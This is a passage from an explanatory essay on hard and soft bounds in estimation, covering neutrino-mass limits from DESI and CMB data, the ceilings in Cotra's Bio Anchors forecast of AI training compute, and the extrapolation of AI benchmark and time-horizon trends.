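The 2025 analysis used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, and CMB data from the Planck satellite and the Atacama Cosmology Telescope. With the floor at zero, the posterior peaked at zero and gave a 95% upper limit of 0.064 eV. More than 90% of the posterior was therefore below 0.059 eV, a range the oscillation experiments rule out. Elbers and colleagues also give limits for the two higher floors.

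| Floor (eV) | 95% upper limit (eV) | Gap between floor and limit (eV) | Limit from a truncated normal curve (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.061 |
| 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.046 | 0.105 |
| 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.035 | 0.139 |

The same data and cosmological model give a limit of 0.064 or 0.105 eV, depending on the floor. The values in the last column come from truncating a single normal curve, with mean −0.101 eV and standard deviation 0.055 eV, at each floor, and they show that truncation explains nearly all of the difference. In every row, the limit comes from the far tail of a distribution centred below zero.

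The floors also affect the comparison between the two orderings. Elbers and colleagues gave each ordering a prior probability of one half and found a posterior probability of 91% for the normal ordering. The data favour a value below both minimums, and the normal ordering does better because its minimum is closer, just as 10 did better than 9 in the earlier example. The 91% is a fair comparison of the two orderings if ΛCDM is right, but it doesn't show that both fit badly.

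### Letting the mass go negative

Elbers and colleagues first looked for the best-fitting summed neutrino mass without using a prior. They fixed the mass at a series of positive values, refitted the other parameters at each one, and plotted how poorly the result matched the data. The points lay close to a parabola, which reached its minimum at −0.036 eV when extended below zero. The Feldman–Cousins method, a standard way to set limits near a physical boundary, then gave a 95% upper limit of 0.053 eV, which is below the oscillation floor.

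Continuing a curve is only a guess at how well negative values would fit. To calculate it, they used an "effective" neutrino mass, which some of them had introduced in an earlier paper. In an expanding universe, the energy of a neutrino with mass m and momentum p is:

energy = √(p² + a²m²)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today. Since the formula squares the mass, a minus sign in front of m would change nothing. The effective version therefore puts the sign in front of the whole expression:

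effective energy = (sign of m) × √(p² + a²m²)

For a positive mass, the two formulas agree. A negative mass gives the neutrinos negative energy and reverses their effects on the universe, so they strengthen clustering instead of weakening it. The negative energy would also disturb the expansion of the early universe, so the model adds enough massless neutrinos to compensate.

Elbers and colleagues then repeated the analysis with a uniform prior from −5 to 5 eV. Keeping only the positive part of the new posterior reproduces the original result. They also tested the method on galaxies from two simulated universes, with summed neutrino masses of 0.059 and 0.24 eV. It recovered both values without bias, so the method doesn't produce negative masses by itself.

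With the real data, the effective mass was −0.101 eV, with a 68% interval from −0.157 to −0.054 eV. This is about two standard deviations below zero and 3.0 below the oscillation floor of 0.059 eV. Only about 0.3% of the posterior probability lies above the floor, and truncating the posterior there multiplies that 0.3% by almost 400. Two other measures of the conflict with the oscillation experiments give 2.7 and 4.0 standard deviations. Elbers and colleagues call the conflict moderate and by no means conclusive.

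They say that a negative value should be read as a sign of an unidentified systematic error, or possibly of new physics that may have nothing to do with neutrinos, not as evidence that neutrinos have negative mass. In ΛCDM, the neutrino mass is one of the few quantities that can adjust to absorb a mismatch between the galaxy data and the CMB. The floor stops it from absorbing the whole mismatch, so some of the remainder shifts other estimates. When the floor was removed, the estimate of the universe's current expansion rate rose from 68.4 to 68.9 kilometres per second per megaparsec, an increase of about twice the error quoted in the bounded analysis.

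### When a tighter limit is bad news

An upper limit on neutrino mass can fall because the data have become more precise or because the value they favor has moved further below the floor. The fitted parabolas distinguish these causes, but a bounded posterior doesn't, because it shows only the tail above the floor. Elbers and colleagues report two improvements that look similar in the limits but have different causes.

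When DESI's second release of BAO data replaced the first, the limit fell from 0.063 to 0.053 eV. The width of the parabola shrank from 0.054 to 0.043 and its lowest point rose from −0.048 to −0.036, so precision improved and the conflict with zero became slightly smaller. Adding the full pattern of galaxy clustering to the first release's BAO data also lowered the limit, from 0.064 to 0.053 eV. Most of that drop came from a larger conflict with zero, since the lowest point fell from −0.052 to −0.063 while the width barely changed, from 0.056 to 0.053.

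The effect can make extra freedom in a model tighten its limits, when it would normally loosen them. In one model, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density stays constant over time but can differ from the value for a cosmological constant. With DESI, CMB and one set of supernova data, this extra freedom tightened the limit on neutrino mass from 0.074 to 0.059 eV. The effective mass in that model was −0.191 eV, and the conflict with the oscillation floor rose to 3.5 standard deviations.

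### Which part of the model is wrong?

Elbers and colleagues trace the negative mass to several features of the data. DESI measures shorter distances than ΛCDM with positive neutrino masses can produce when fitted to the CMB. The small-scale CMB pattern appears more smoothed by lensing than expected, and Planck's large-scale polarization measurements make it hard to explain the extra lensing another way.

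A simple error in the measured distances seems unlikely, because it would have to exceed 1% in every galaxy sample, well above any known error. Three versions of the Planck analysis gave negative masses, between −0.067 and −0.101 eV. CMB data alone gave −0.11 eV, and an analysis that relied partly on how neutrinos affect galaxy clustering gave −0.19 eV, but both results are within two standard deviations of the oscillation floor. The conflict becomes significant only when CMB and BAO data are combined.

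Two papers offer their own explanations. *Negative neutrino mass or negative dark energy?* (Kıbrıs, Elbers and colleagues, 2026) changes the model of dark energy. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (Sullivan, de Belsunce and Ivanov, 2026) keeps ΛCDM and drops some of the CMB data. The table compares their results with those of the 2025 analysis.

| Analysis | What changed | Summed mass and 68% interval (eV) |
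|---|---|---|
| Elbers and colleagues | Nothing: ΛCDM with DESI and CMB data | −0.101 (−0.157 to −0.054) |
| Elbers and colleagues | Dark energy varies over time | 0.000 (−0.081 to 0.10) |
| Elbers and colleagues | The same, with supernova data added | −0.044 (−0.128 to 0.040) |
| Kıbrıs and colleagues | Nothing: ΛCDM with DESI, CMB and supernova data | −0.075 (−0.128 to −0.036) |
| Kıbrıs and colleagues | Vacuum energy switches sign | 0.055 (0.005 to 0.105) |
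| Sullivan and colleagues | Higher optical depth, without Planck's large-scale polarization | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) |

**Changing dark energy.** If the density of dark energy varies over time, the universe's expansion history can fit both the DESI and CMB data with positive neutrino masses. With these data alone, the posterior peaks at a positive value, although its mean is zero. They constrain dark energy only weakly, so the result depends on the priors for how dark energy behaves. Adding supernovae reduces that dependence but moves the estimate back below zero, to between −0.026 and −0.078 eV depending on the set of supernovae. All of these results are compatible with the oscillation floor. If only positive masses are allowed, the upper limit in this model from DESI and CMB data alone is 0.163 eV.

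Elbers and colleagues found that the evidence for changing dark energy weakened when they allowed negative neutrino masses. Negative masses and changing dark energy absorb much of the same mismatch, so part of the case for changing dark energy depends on the floor under the neutrino mass. The galaxy data alone also provide little evidence for changing dark energy. Forero-Sánchez, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, analysed DESI's data without the CMB and found that the data differed from ΛCDM by only 1.4 standard deviations.

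**Vacuum energy that switches sign.** Kıbrıs and colleagues compared several models of dark energy to see which could reproduce the effects of a negative neutrino mass. In one of them, the cosmological constant was negative in the past and then switched to its present positive value. The negative energy slowed the expansion, which gave matter more time to clump and strengthened the lensing. Faster expansion after the switch produced the short distances that DESI measures. According to the fit, the switch happened when the universe was less than about 30% of its present size. This was the only model they considered that recovered positive masses in this way, but it did not have the strongest statistical support overall. The fitted mass is close to the oscillation floor, but only about one standard deviation from zero.

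**A higher optical depth.** The optical depth, τ (tau), measures how much of the CMB's light scattered off electrons that the first stars and galaxies had stripped from atoms. Scattering weakens the pattern in the CMB, so Planck precisely measures only the strength of the original fluctuations multiplied by e^(−2τ). If τ is higher, the original fluctuations were stronger and matter should have clumped more. Neutrinos could then have reduced the clumping without contradicting the observed lensing.

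Elbers and colleagues had already tried raising τ from 0.054 to 0.074, an increase of about three times its error, which reduced the conflict with the oscillation floor from 3.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. In July 2026, Sullivan and colleagues removed Planck's large-scale polarization data, the main source of the low τ, and used a prior on τ of 0.11 ± 0.006. This would make the original fluctuations about 10% stronger than with a τ of 0.06. They also repeated the fit with negative masses allowed, using two other combinations of CMB data. Both combinations had favoured negative masses when the polarization data were included, but with the higher τ the mass estimates rose to around zero or above.

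They describe their estimate of 0.10 eV as a tentative detection of neutrino mass, but it is weak evidence that the problem is solved. They chose τ = 0.11 by requiring that neutrino masses be positive and that the CMB and DESI agree on the universe's expansion rate, so a positive mass can't independently confirm that value. Other cosmological data do support it, giving estimates of τ between 0.10 and 0.11. But Planck's polarization data give about 0.06 with an error of 0.005, so the explanation works only if those data are wrong by ten times their stated error. New measurements of large-scale polarization, such as those from the planned LiteBIRD satellite, could test this directly.

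### Putting the floor back

Although the floor is valid, removing it showed how far the best fit is from any possible mass, and let physicists see whether a change to the model reduces the conflict or only widens the errors. This approach can't show which change is correct, because very different changes bring the mass back to zero or above. The size of the negative value also depends on how one defines a negative mass. Elbers and colleagues got −0.036 eV by continuing a parabola and −0.101 eV by reversing the sign of the energy, while Sullivan and colleagues extended the predicted effects of a small mass linearly below zero.

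Elbers and colleagues kept the floor at zero for their headline limit of 0.064 eV. The headline estimate from Sullivan and colleagues is also for the ordinary mass, not the effective one, and Kıbrıs and colleagues treat the effective mass only as a diagnostic. A soft bound like the one biologists use for fossils would work badly here. If a physicist put 99% of the prior uniformly on 0 to 5 eV and 1% on −5 to 0, the DESI result would raise the probability of a negative mass to roughly 20%. More data with the same fault would raise it further, as with the faulty instrument in the earlier example. It is better to keep the hard bound when estimating the mass and to test the model in a separate analysis without it.

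That separate analysis will matter more as the data improve. The complete DESI survey should measure the summed mass with an error of about 0.02 eV. If the best fit stayed at −0.101 eV, an analysis with a floor at zero would give an upper limit of about 0.011 eV, far enough below the oscillation floor to make the conflict obvious. A floor at 0.059 eV uses more of what physicists know, but it would give a limit of about 0.066 eV, which would look like a precise and plausible measurement with the lightest neutrino almost massless.

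## Forecasting compute: the ceilings in the Bio Anchors model

Neutrino mass cannot be below zero, however the measurements turn out. People who forecast artificial intelligence rarely have a bound that firm, because no known law of nature sets how much computation an advanced AI system needs or how much anyone will pay for it. Bio Anchors, the best-known attempt to estimate both, has several ceilings that its author chose by judgement. AI has since grown much faster than she assumed. The model's dates were late, and most of the error in its central forecast came from the growth rates rather than the ceilings.

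### What the model compares

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depends on how many arithmetic operations are needed to train such a model with 2020 methods, and how many a developer could pay for in each later year. The number a developer could pay for rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, while better algorithms reduce the number needed. Forecasters often combine these trends into effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

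Nobody knew how much compute would be required, so Cotra made six estimates, which she called anchors, from comparisons with biology. Each is a probability distribution covering many orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten).

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
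| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized neural network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, but with minutes to days of experience at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
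| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight. Cotra assumed that the network would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to judge whether a change to the network was an improvement, and its median here is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Training on roughly 10¹⁴ stretches of that length gives the estimate:

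10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ operations

According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, combining all the anchors with the forecasts of affordability gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050, then brought it forward to 2040 in 2022.

### The ceilings

Cotra calculated the figure for evolution by assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, that the typical one was a tiny creature whose nervous system performed about 10,000 operations per second, and that this continued for 10¹⁶ seconds. Multiplying the three gives 10⁴¹ operations. People often treat this as the most that training could need, since human engineers ought to do at least as well as natural selection. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*,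 call it a soft upper bound. It works as a soft bound in the distribution because it is the median of its own anchor, which therefore puts half its probability on higher values, and the "none of these" option adds another 10% beyond the anchor.

However, this soft ceiling on computation becomes a hard limit on dates. If the requirement with 2020 methods exceeds what the evolution anchor predicts, Cotra assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century. She calls this assumption somewhat conservative. In that 10% of cases, the model assigns zero probability to a date such as 2060.

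The forecasts of affordability have three more ceilings:

- **Spending.** The largest training run costs at most 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year.
- **Hardware prices.** The number of operations a dollar buys rises by about 6 OOMs after 2025 and levels off at 10²⁴.
- **Algorithms.** Improvements reduce the requirement by at most 2 to 5 OOMs, depending on the anchor.

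The first two together limit how much compute anyone can afford. The US economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020, and at 3% growth it would reach about $220 trillion by 2100. One percent of that is $2.2 trillion, which would buy about 2 × 10³⁶ operations at 10²⁴ operations per dollar. By then the evolution anchor's median would have fallen by its full 5 orders of magnitude, from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ operations, making it just affordable. Without that reduction, it would cost about 45,000 times the available budget.

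Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends Bio Anchors as a way to bound the date of transformative AI. A late bound based on the evolution anchor depends heavily on the ceilings, because raising or lowering any of them modestly would change whether the anchor's median can be reached.

### How long the room for better algorithms lasts

The model reduces each anchor's compute requirement at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum reduction. For the lifetime anchor, the maximum is 2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, or about 6.6 halvings. At one halving every 3.5 years, reaching it takes about 23 years. If efficiency triples every year, it takes only 4.2 years, because 3 to the power 4.2 is about 100.

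| Anchor | Halving time in the model (years) | Allowance (OOMs) | Years it lasts at that rate | Years it lasts if efficiency triples annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 | 2 | 23 | 4.2 |
| Short horizon | 3 | 2 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Genome | 3 | 3 | 30 | 6.3 |
| Medium horizon | 2 | 3 | 20 | 6.3 |
| Long horizon | 2 | 4 | 27 | 8.4 |
| Evolution | 2 | 5 | 33 | 10.5 |

Threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency are close to recent measurements. Starting from 2020, gains at that rate would have reached the model's ceilings for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors in 2024, and for the genome and medium-horizon anchors in 2026. A Bayesian who set a hard ceiling of 2 orders of magnitude on algorithmic progress and took the measurements at face value would now have a posterior concentrated at that ceiling.

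But researchers have measured how much less computation it takes to repeat a known result, while Cotra's ceilings apply to the computation needed for a transformative model, which nobody had trained. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. She expected the computation needed for a transformative model to fall more slowly, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but can approach a transformative model only through such proxies. She also thought a transformative model might need advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

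The measurements could also err in the other direction. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites later research in which the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so there was little left to gain, while frontier systems had much more room to improve. The data therefore can't show directly that an allowance was too small. A forecaster would also need a likelihood that connects efficiency on existing tasks to efficiency on a transformative one and includes uncertainty about that connection.

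The ceilings on algorithmic progress are not physical limits. Even after the largest reduction the model allows, the lifetime anchor's median is 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times Cotra's estimate of what the brain performs over 32 years. Humans reach adult intelligence with less computation, although evolution may have given babies a head start that an AI system would have to acquire in training.

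### Effective compute grew three times as fast as expected

The comparison in Astral Codex Ten comes from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Tom Davidson published that version in 2023, adding the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the measured rate a 140,000-fold one.

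Raw training computation happened to grow 3.6 times a year, the same rate the forecasts had implied with algorithmic progress included. Algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year, but the forecasts had assumed about 1.3, which implied growth in raw computation of about 2.8 times a year (3.6 divided by 1.3). The annual error was therefore a factor of about 2.3 for algorithms and 1.3 for everything else, so algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had said that, of the main inputs, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

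Estimates of this rate differ a great deal, partly because they cover different tasks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval from 2 to 22 months. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Epoch AI put the halving time at 0.75 years in 2022, while superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in a tournament that year expected 1.6 years for image recognition.

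| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions for transformative AI | 24 to 42 | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Superforecasters, image recognition, 2024 to 2030 | 19 | 1.5 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 | 1.7 times |
| Solving standard optimization problems, 1996 to 2017 | 13 | 1.9 times |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 9 | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 8 (2 to 22) | 2.8 times (1.5 to 64) |
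| Figure in Crox's comparison | 7.6 | 3.0 times |

The interval from Ho and colleagues is so wide that progress could use up a 2-OOM allowance in anywhere from about 1 to 12 years. But even the slowest rate in that interval is faster than any rate in Cotra's model. If progress on language models is a fair guide to progress towards transformative AI, her rates were too low, though nobody knows exactly by how much.

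### How many years the ceilings added

The ceilings can be separated from the growth rates with a simplified version of the model. Cotra expected the largest training run in 2025 to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the run would use 4 × 10²⁶ operations. In the simplified version, spending then doubles every 2 years, hardware prices halve every 2.5 years, and each anchor's requirement falls from its 2020 median at the model's rate. For the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute therefore grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. This is less than 3.6 because, as Epoch AI explains, Cotra expected rapid growth before 2025 and slower growth afterwards.

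The table gives the year in which each median becomes affordable, first with all the ceilings in place, then with none, and then with no ceilings and the measured growth of 10.7 times a year.

| Anchor | Model's rates, with ceilings | Model's rates, no ceilings | Measured rate, no ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2044 | 2033 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2052 | 2036 |
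| Evolution | 2078 | 2059 | 2039 |

For the short- and medium-horizon anchors, removing the ceilings changes the forecast date by less than a year, while the faster growth rate brings it forward by 8 and 11 years respectively. The ceilings have little effect because the model reaches them so late. In 2026, the spending cap is about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, while the largest training run in the model costs about $1.4 billion. Spending doesn't reach the cap until about 2042, and the medium-horizon allowance for algorithmic progress doesn't run out until about 2045.

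The ceilings matter much more for anchors with high compute requirements. They delay the long-horizon median by about 11 years and the evolution median by about 19. These two anchors together have a quarter of the total weight, so the ceilings mainly affect the later part of the model's forecast, such as the probability it gives to dates after 2060.

The last column extends a five-year trend by as much as 14 years, so it is not a forecast. Still, Crox's own calculation produced a shift in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, when he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

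### Single values that data cannot change

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, called the model overconfident because it treated the halving time of hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms as single values instead of distributions. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same criticism and extends it to spending. The compute requirement has a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide, but the final range of dates leaves out any uncertainty about how fast developers will approach it.

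Fixing a quantity at a single value is the hardest possible bound, because it gives every other value a probability of zero. Suppose Cotra had instead given 95% probability to an annual gain of 1.3 times and 5% to a gain of 3 times. A piece of evidence five times as probable under the faster rate as under the slower one would have raised the faster rate's probability from 5% to 21%, and a second, independent piece of the same strength would have raised it to 57%. With a fixed rate, unexpectedly capable AI systems can only count as evidence that the requirement is low. The floor on neutrino mass had a similar effect, pushing part of a mismatch into the estimate of the universe's expansion rate.

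Users of Cotra's spreadsheet can enter a different rate, and she encouraged them to. Doing so replaces the prior by hand, for reasons that come from outside the model. She also offered aggressive and conservative versions, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

Making the inputs uncertain would not have shown which way they were wrong. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gave a probability of about 80% that the hardware forecast was too optimistic, and concluded that a corrected model would give later dates as well as a wider range. A reader replied that more uncertainty also makes very early dates more probable. The reply has held up better, since Cotra's hardware forecast proved fairly accurate and her large error was about algorithms.

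A range can also be too narrow. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted how much computing a dollar would buy in 2024. Hadshar reports that by July 2023 the actual figure was already outside the 90% interval around the superforecasters' median. Their median forecasts for hardware, spending and algorithms would have moved the model's date to about 2090. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years.

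### Floors that rise with each training run

Cotra's distribution also has a floor, based on observation. In 2019, the largest training run was for AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. It took about 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million. Cotra argues that if a transformative model needed no more than that, some company would probably have trained one already or made a great deal of money from a less capable version. Because neither had happened, she gave requirements below 10²³ operations a probability of about zero.

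She gradually weakened the evidence between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The prior kept half its density at 10²⁵, three-quarters at 10²⁶, and all of it above 10²⁷. She then rescaled what remained. The update removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, but less than 5% of any other anchor's. The lifetime anchor's median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

Truncation is a reasonable approximation here because the absence of transformative AI by 2020 would have been very improbable if 10²² operations had been enough. The likelihood of that absence is still not exactly zero, because Cotra based the requirement on what researchers could achieve with 2020 methods after two to five years of design work, and nobody had made that effort at every scale. One run without a transformative result shows only that its design and data were insufficient. The floor also applies only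 to 2020 methods, and Cotra notes that better algorithms could later bring the requirement below 10²³.

Every larger run since then has raised the floor. An earlier projection by Epoch AI put the largest run of 2025 at about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the median of every anchor. But a run in 2025 also had better algorithms, so it is evidence against requirements higher than its size alone suggests. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, the run was equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations with 2020 methods. If they improved by a factor of 3 a year, it was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸, which is above the lifetime anchor's median.

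Faster algorithmic progress has two opposite effects on the forecast. It brings high requirements within reach sooner, but it also means developers have already tried more of the low ones. A ceiling on algorithmic progress limits both effects. With the lifetime anchor's allowance of 2 orders of magnitude, the 2025 run could count for no more than 8 × 10²⁷ operations, however efficient its algorithms were.

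Astral Codex Ten goes further and treats the shortest horizon, measured in seconds, as ruled out. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet transformative AI has not arrived. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the length of a task that a system can complete differs from the amount of experience it needs to learn from. The most recent runs are also weaker evidence than older ones, since the effects of a transformative model would take time to appear in the economy. The lifetime anchor has only 5% of the weight, so ruling it out would barely change the overall forecast.

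### Limits from physics and limits from supply

Physics limits computing through Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules of electricity. Reaching the model's price ceiling of 10²⁴ operations per dollar would leave at most 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each operation, enough to erase about 12,500 bits. The ceiling is therefore consistent with Landauer's principle if each operation erases fewer bits than that.

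Whether silicon chips can get there is much less certain. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 400 watts. Even if the chips were free, they would have to become about 37,000 times as energy-efficient to reach the ceiling. Silicon transistors need far more energy than Landauer's minimum to switch reliably, so the ceiling on hardware may be too high. Cotra thought new technologies might help, including optical and reversible computing. Landauer's minimum assumes a machine that erases bits, so it would not apply in the same way to reversible computing, which avoids erasing them.

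Calculations based on physics also give very different estimates for the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt discuss one by Ege Erdil, which uses Landauer's principle to convert the energy the Earth received from the Sun into 10⁴⁵ operations. They consider this too high, because living things compute far less efficiently than the principle allows. Using the efficiency of the human brain instead gives 6 × 10⁴⁰, and that of the whole human body gives 2 × 10⁴⁰, which they prefer as an upper bound.

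The law of physics is the firmest part of these calculations, and most of the differences between them come from the assumptions around it. The sunlight that reached the Earth in 10¹⁶ seconds would be enough for about 6 × 10⁵³ erasures, so even 10⁴⁵ depends on how much of that energy one counts and how many erasures an operation takes. Ahuja and Schmidt also list objections that would raise the anchor. Evolution may have been lucky to produce human intelligence, which could raise the anchor by up to 6 orders of magnitude. Simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules would take about 10⁶⁰ operations. A forecaster who made any of these numbers a hard ceiling would be treating the assumptions as if they were as certain as the physics.

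Developers will probably hit supply limits long before any of these. One reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, who works in the chip industry, points out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. At those rates, a leading factory, which cost $17 billion in 2020, would cost as much as the entire world's output by about 2080. The trend must therefore break, but nobody can tell from it when that will happen or what will replace it. The machines that print the most advanced chips are also scarce. Their only maker, ASML, sold 42 in 2021, for about €150 million each.

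Power may become scarce sooner. Epoch AI expects it to be the first constraint on training this decade, followed by chip manufacturing capacity, but still thinks a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations will probably be possible by 2030. The inputs to Cotra's model give about 9 × 10²⁷ for that year, so the estimated supply limit is more than twenty times her forecast. Exceeding that limit would require new power plants, faster connections between distant data centres and many more chip factories. Enough investment could provide all of these and raise the limit, so it is best treated as a soft bound.

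Growth could still slow before then. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, and that natural text for training will run out at about the same time. At that pace, it would take another 20 to 25 years to match the progress made in the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT. A forecaster who replaced Cotra's growth rate with a fixed 10.7 times a year could not learn from such a slowdown.

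## Forecasting benchmark progress: limits of the test and limits of the system

Forecasters also extrapolate from AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score is usually the share of tasks a system gets right, so it cannot exceed 100%, and a hard bound at 100% is safe. Many forecasters have a lower ceiling in mind, perhaps because they think some questions are faulty and no system can get them right, or because they expect progress to level off before systems master the test. Both beliefs are empirical guesses, and a hard bound based on either can fail within months.

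### Why early scores barely constrain the ceiling

Forecasters who expect progress to level off often fit an S-shaped curve, also known as a sigmoid or logistic curve:

score at time t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the upper asymptote, the maximum that the curve approaches but never reaches. The speed of the rise depends on k, and m is the date when the score is half of L. Growth accelerates until m, the inflection point, and slows afterwards. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula reduces to an exponential:

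score ≈ L e^(−km) × e^(kt)

Early data can determine the growth rate k and the product L e^(−km), but not the ceiling L itself, because a low ceiling with an early midpoint m can give the same product as a high ceiling with a late one. Similarly, DNA data can determine the product of evolutionary rate and time, but not either one alone.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the best system scores 1%. The table compares two curves that start at 1% with the same k, one with a ceiling of 100% and the other with a ceiling of 40%. The last column gives the typical factor by which all the scores so far would favour the first curve if it were correct.

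| Years since the first score | Score, ceiling of 100% | Score, ceiling of 40% | Evidence for the 100% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 3.7% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 6.8% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 11.6% | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 24.4% | 18.0% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 39.3% | 24.9% | about 700 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 38.5% | – |

After a year and a half, the best score has risen more than sevenfold, but the evidence favours the higher ceiling, which is the correct one, by only 4%. An analyst who initially gave the lower ceiling a 90% probability would still give it about 90%, and would forecast a score of 44% for the fifth year. An analyst who initially gave it 10% would forecast 86% from the same four scores. By the third year, both would be at least 98% sure of the higher ceiling.

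Real analysts also have to estimate k and m. This lets the lower curve fit the early scores even better, so the data take longer to distinguish the two curves.

### Exponential and S-shaped fits to the same data

The best-known dispute over the shape of the curve concerns time horizons, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Unlike a percentage, this measure has no built-in maximum. The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

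According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fitted the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small differences in the early data can produce very different asymptotes.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It had an inflection point on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate growth had already begun to slow. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

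They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Both curves were judged on the data used to fit them, and the S-shaped curve has an extra parameter. It was also fitted by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, while METR's exponential was fitted by minimizing errors in the horizon's logarithm. When errors are measured in the horizon itself, missing a two-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 12 minutes, while overestimating a five-second horizon tenfold is an error of only 45 seconds. The most recent models therefore determine most of the S-shaped curve's fit.

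An S-shaped curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point, so this one implies a ceiling of about twice the mid-2025 horizon. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August, had one of about 137, so the ceiling was roughly four hours. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had by then moved to a larger set of tasks, which put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, but raising the ceiling in proportion only brings it to about six hours.

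The original exponential trend was also too slow. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes gives about 7 hours for March 2026. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more.

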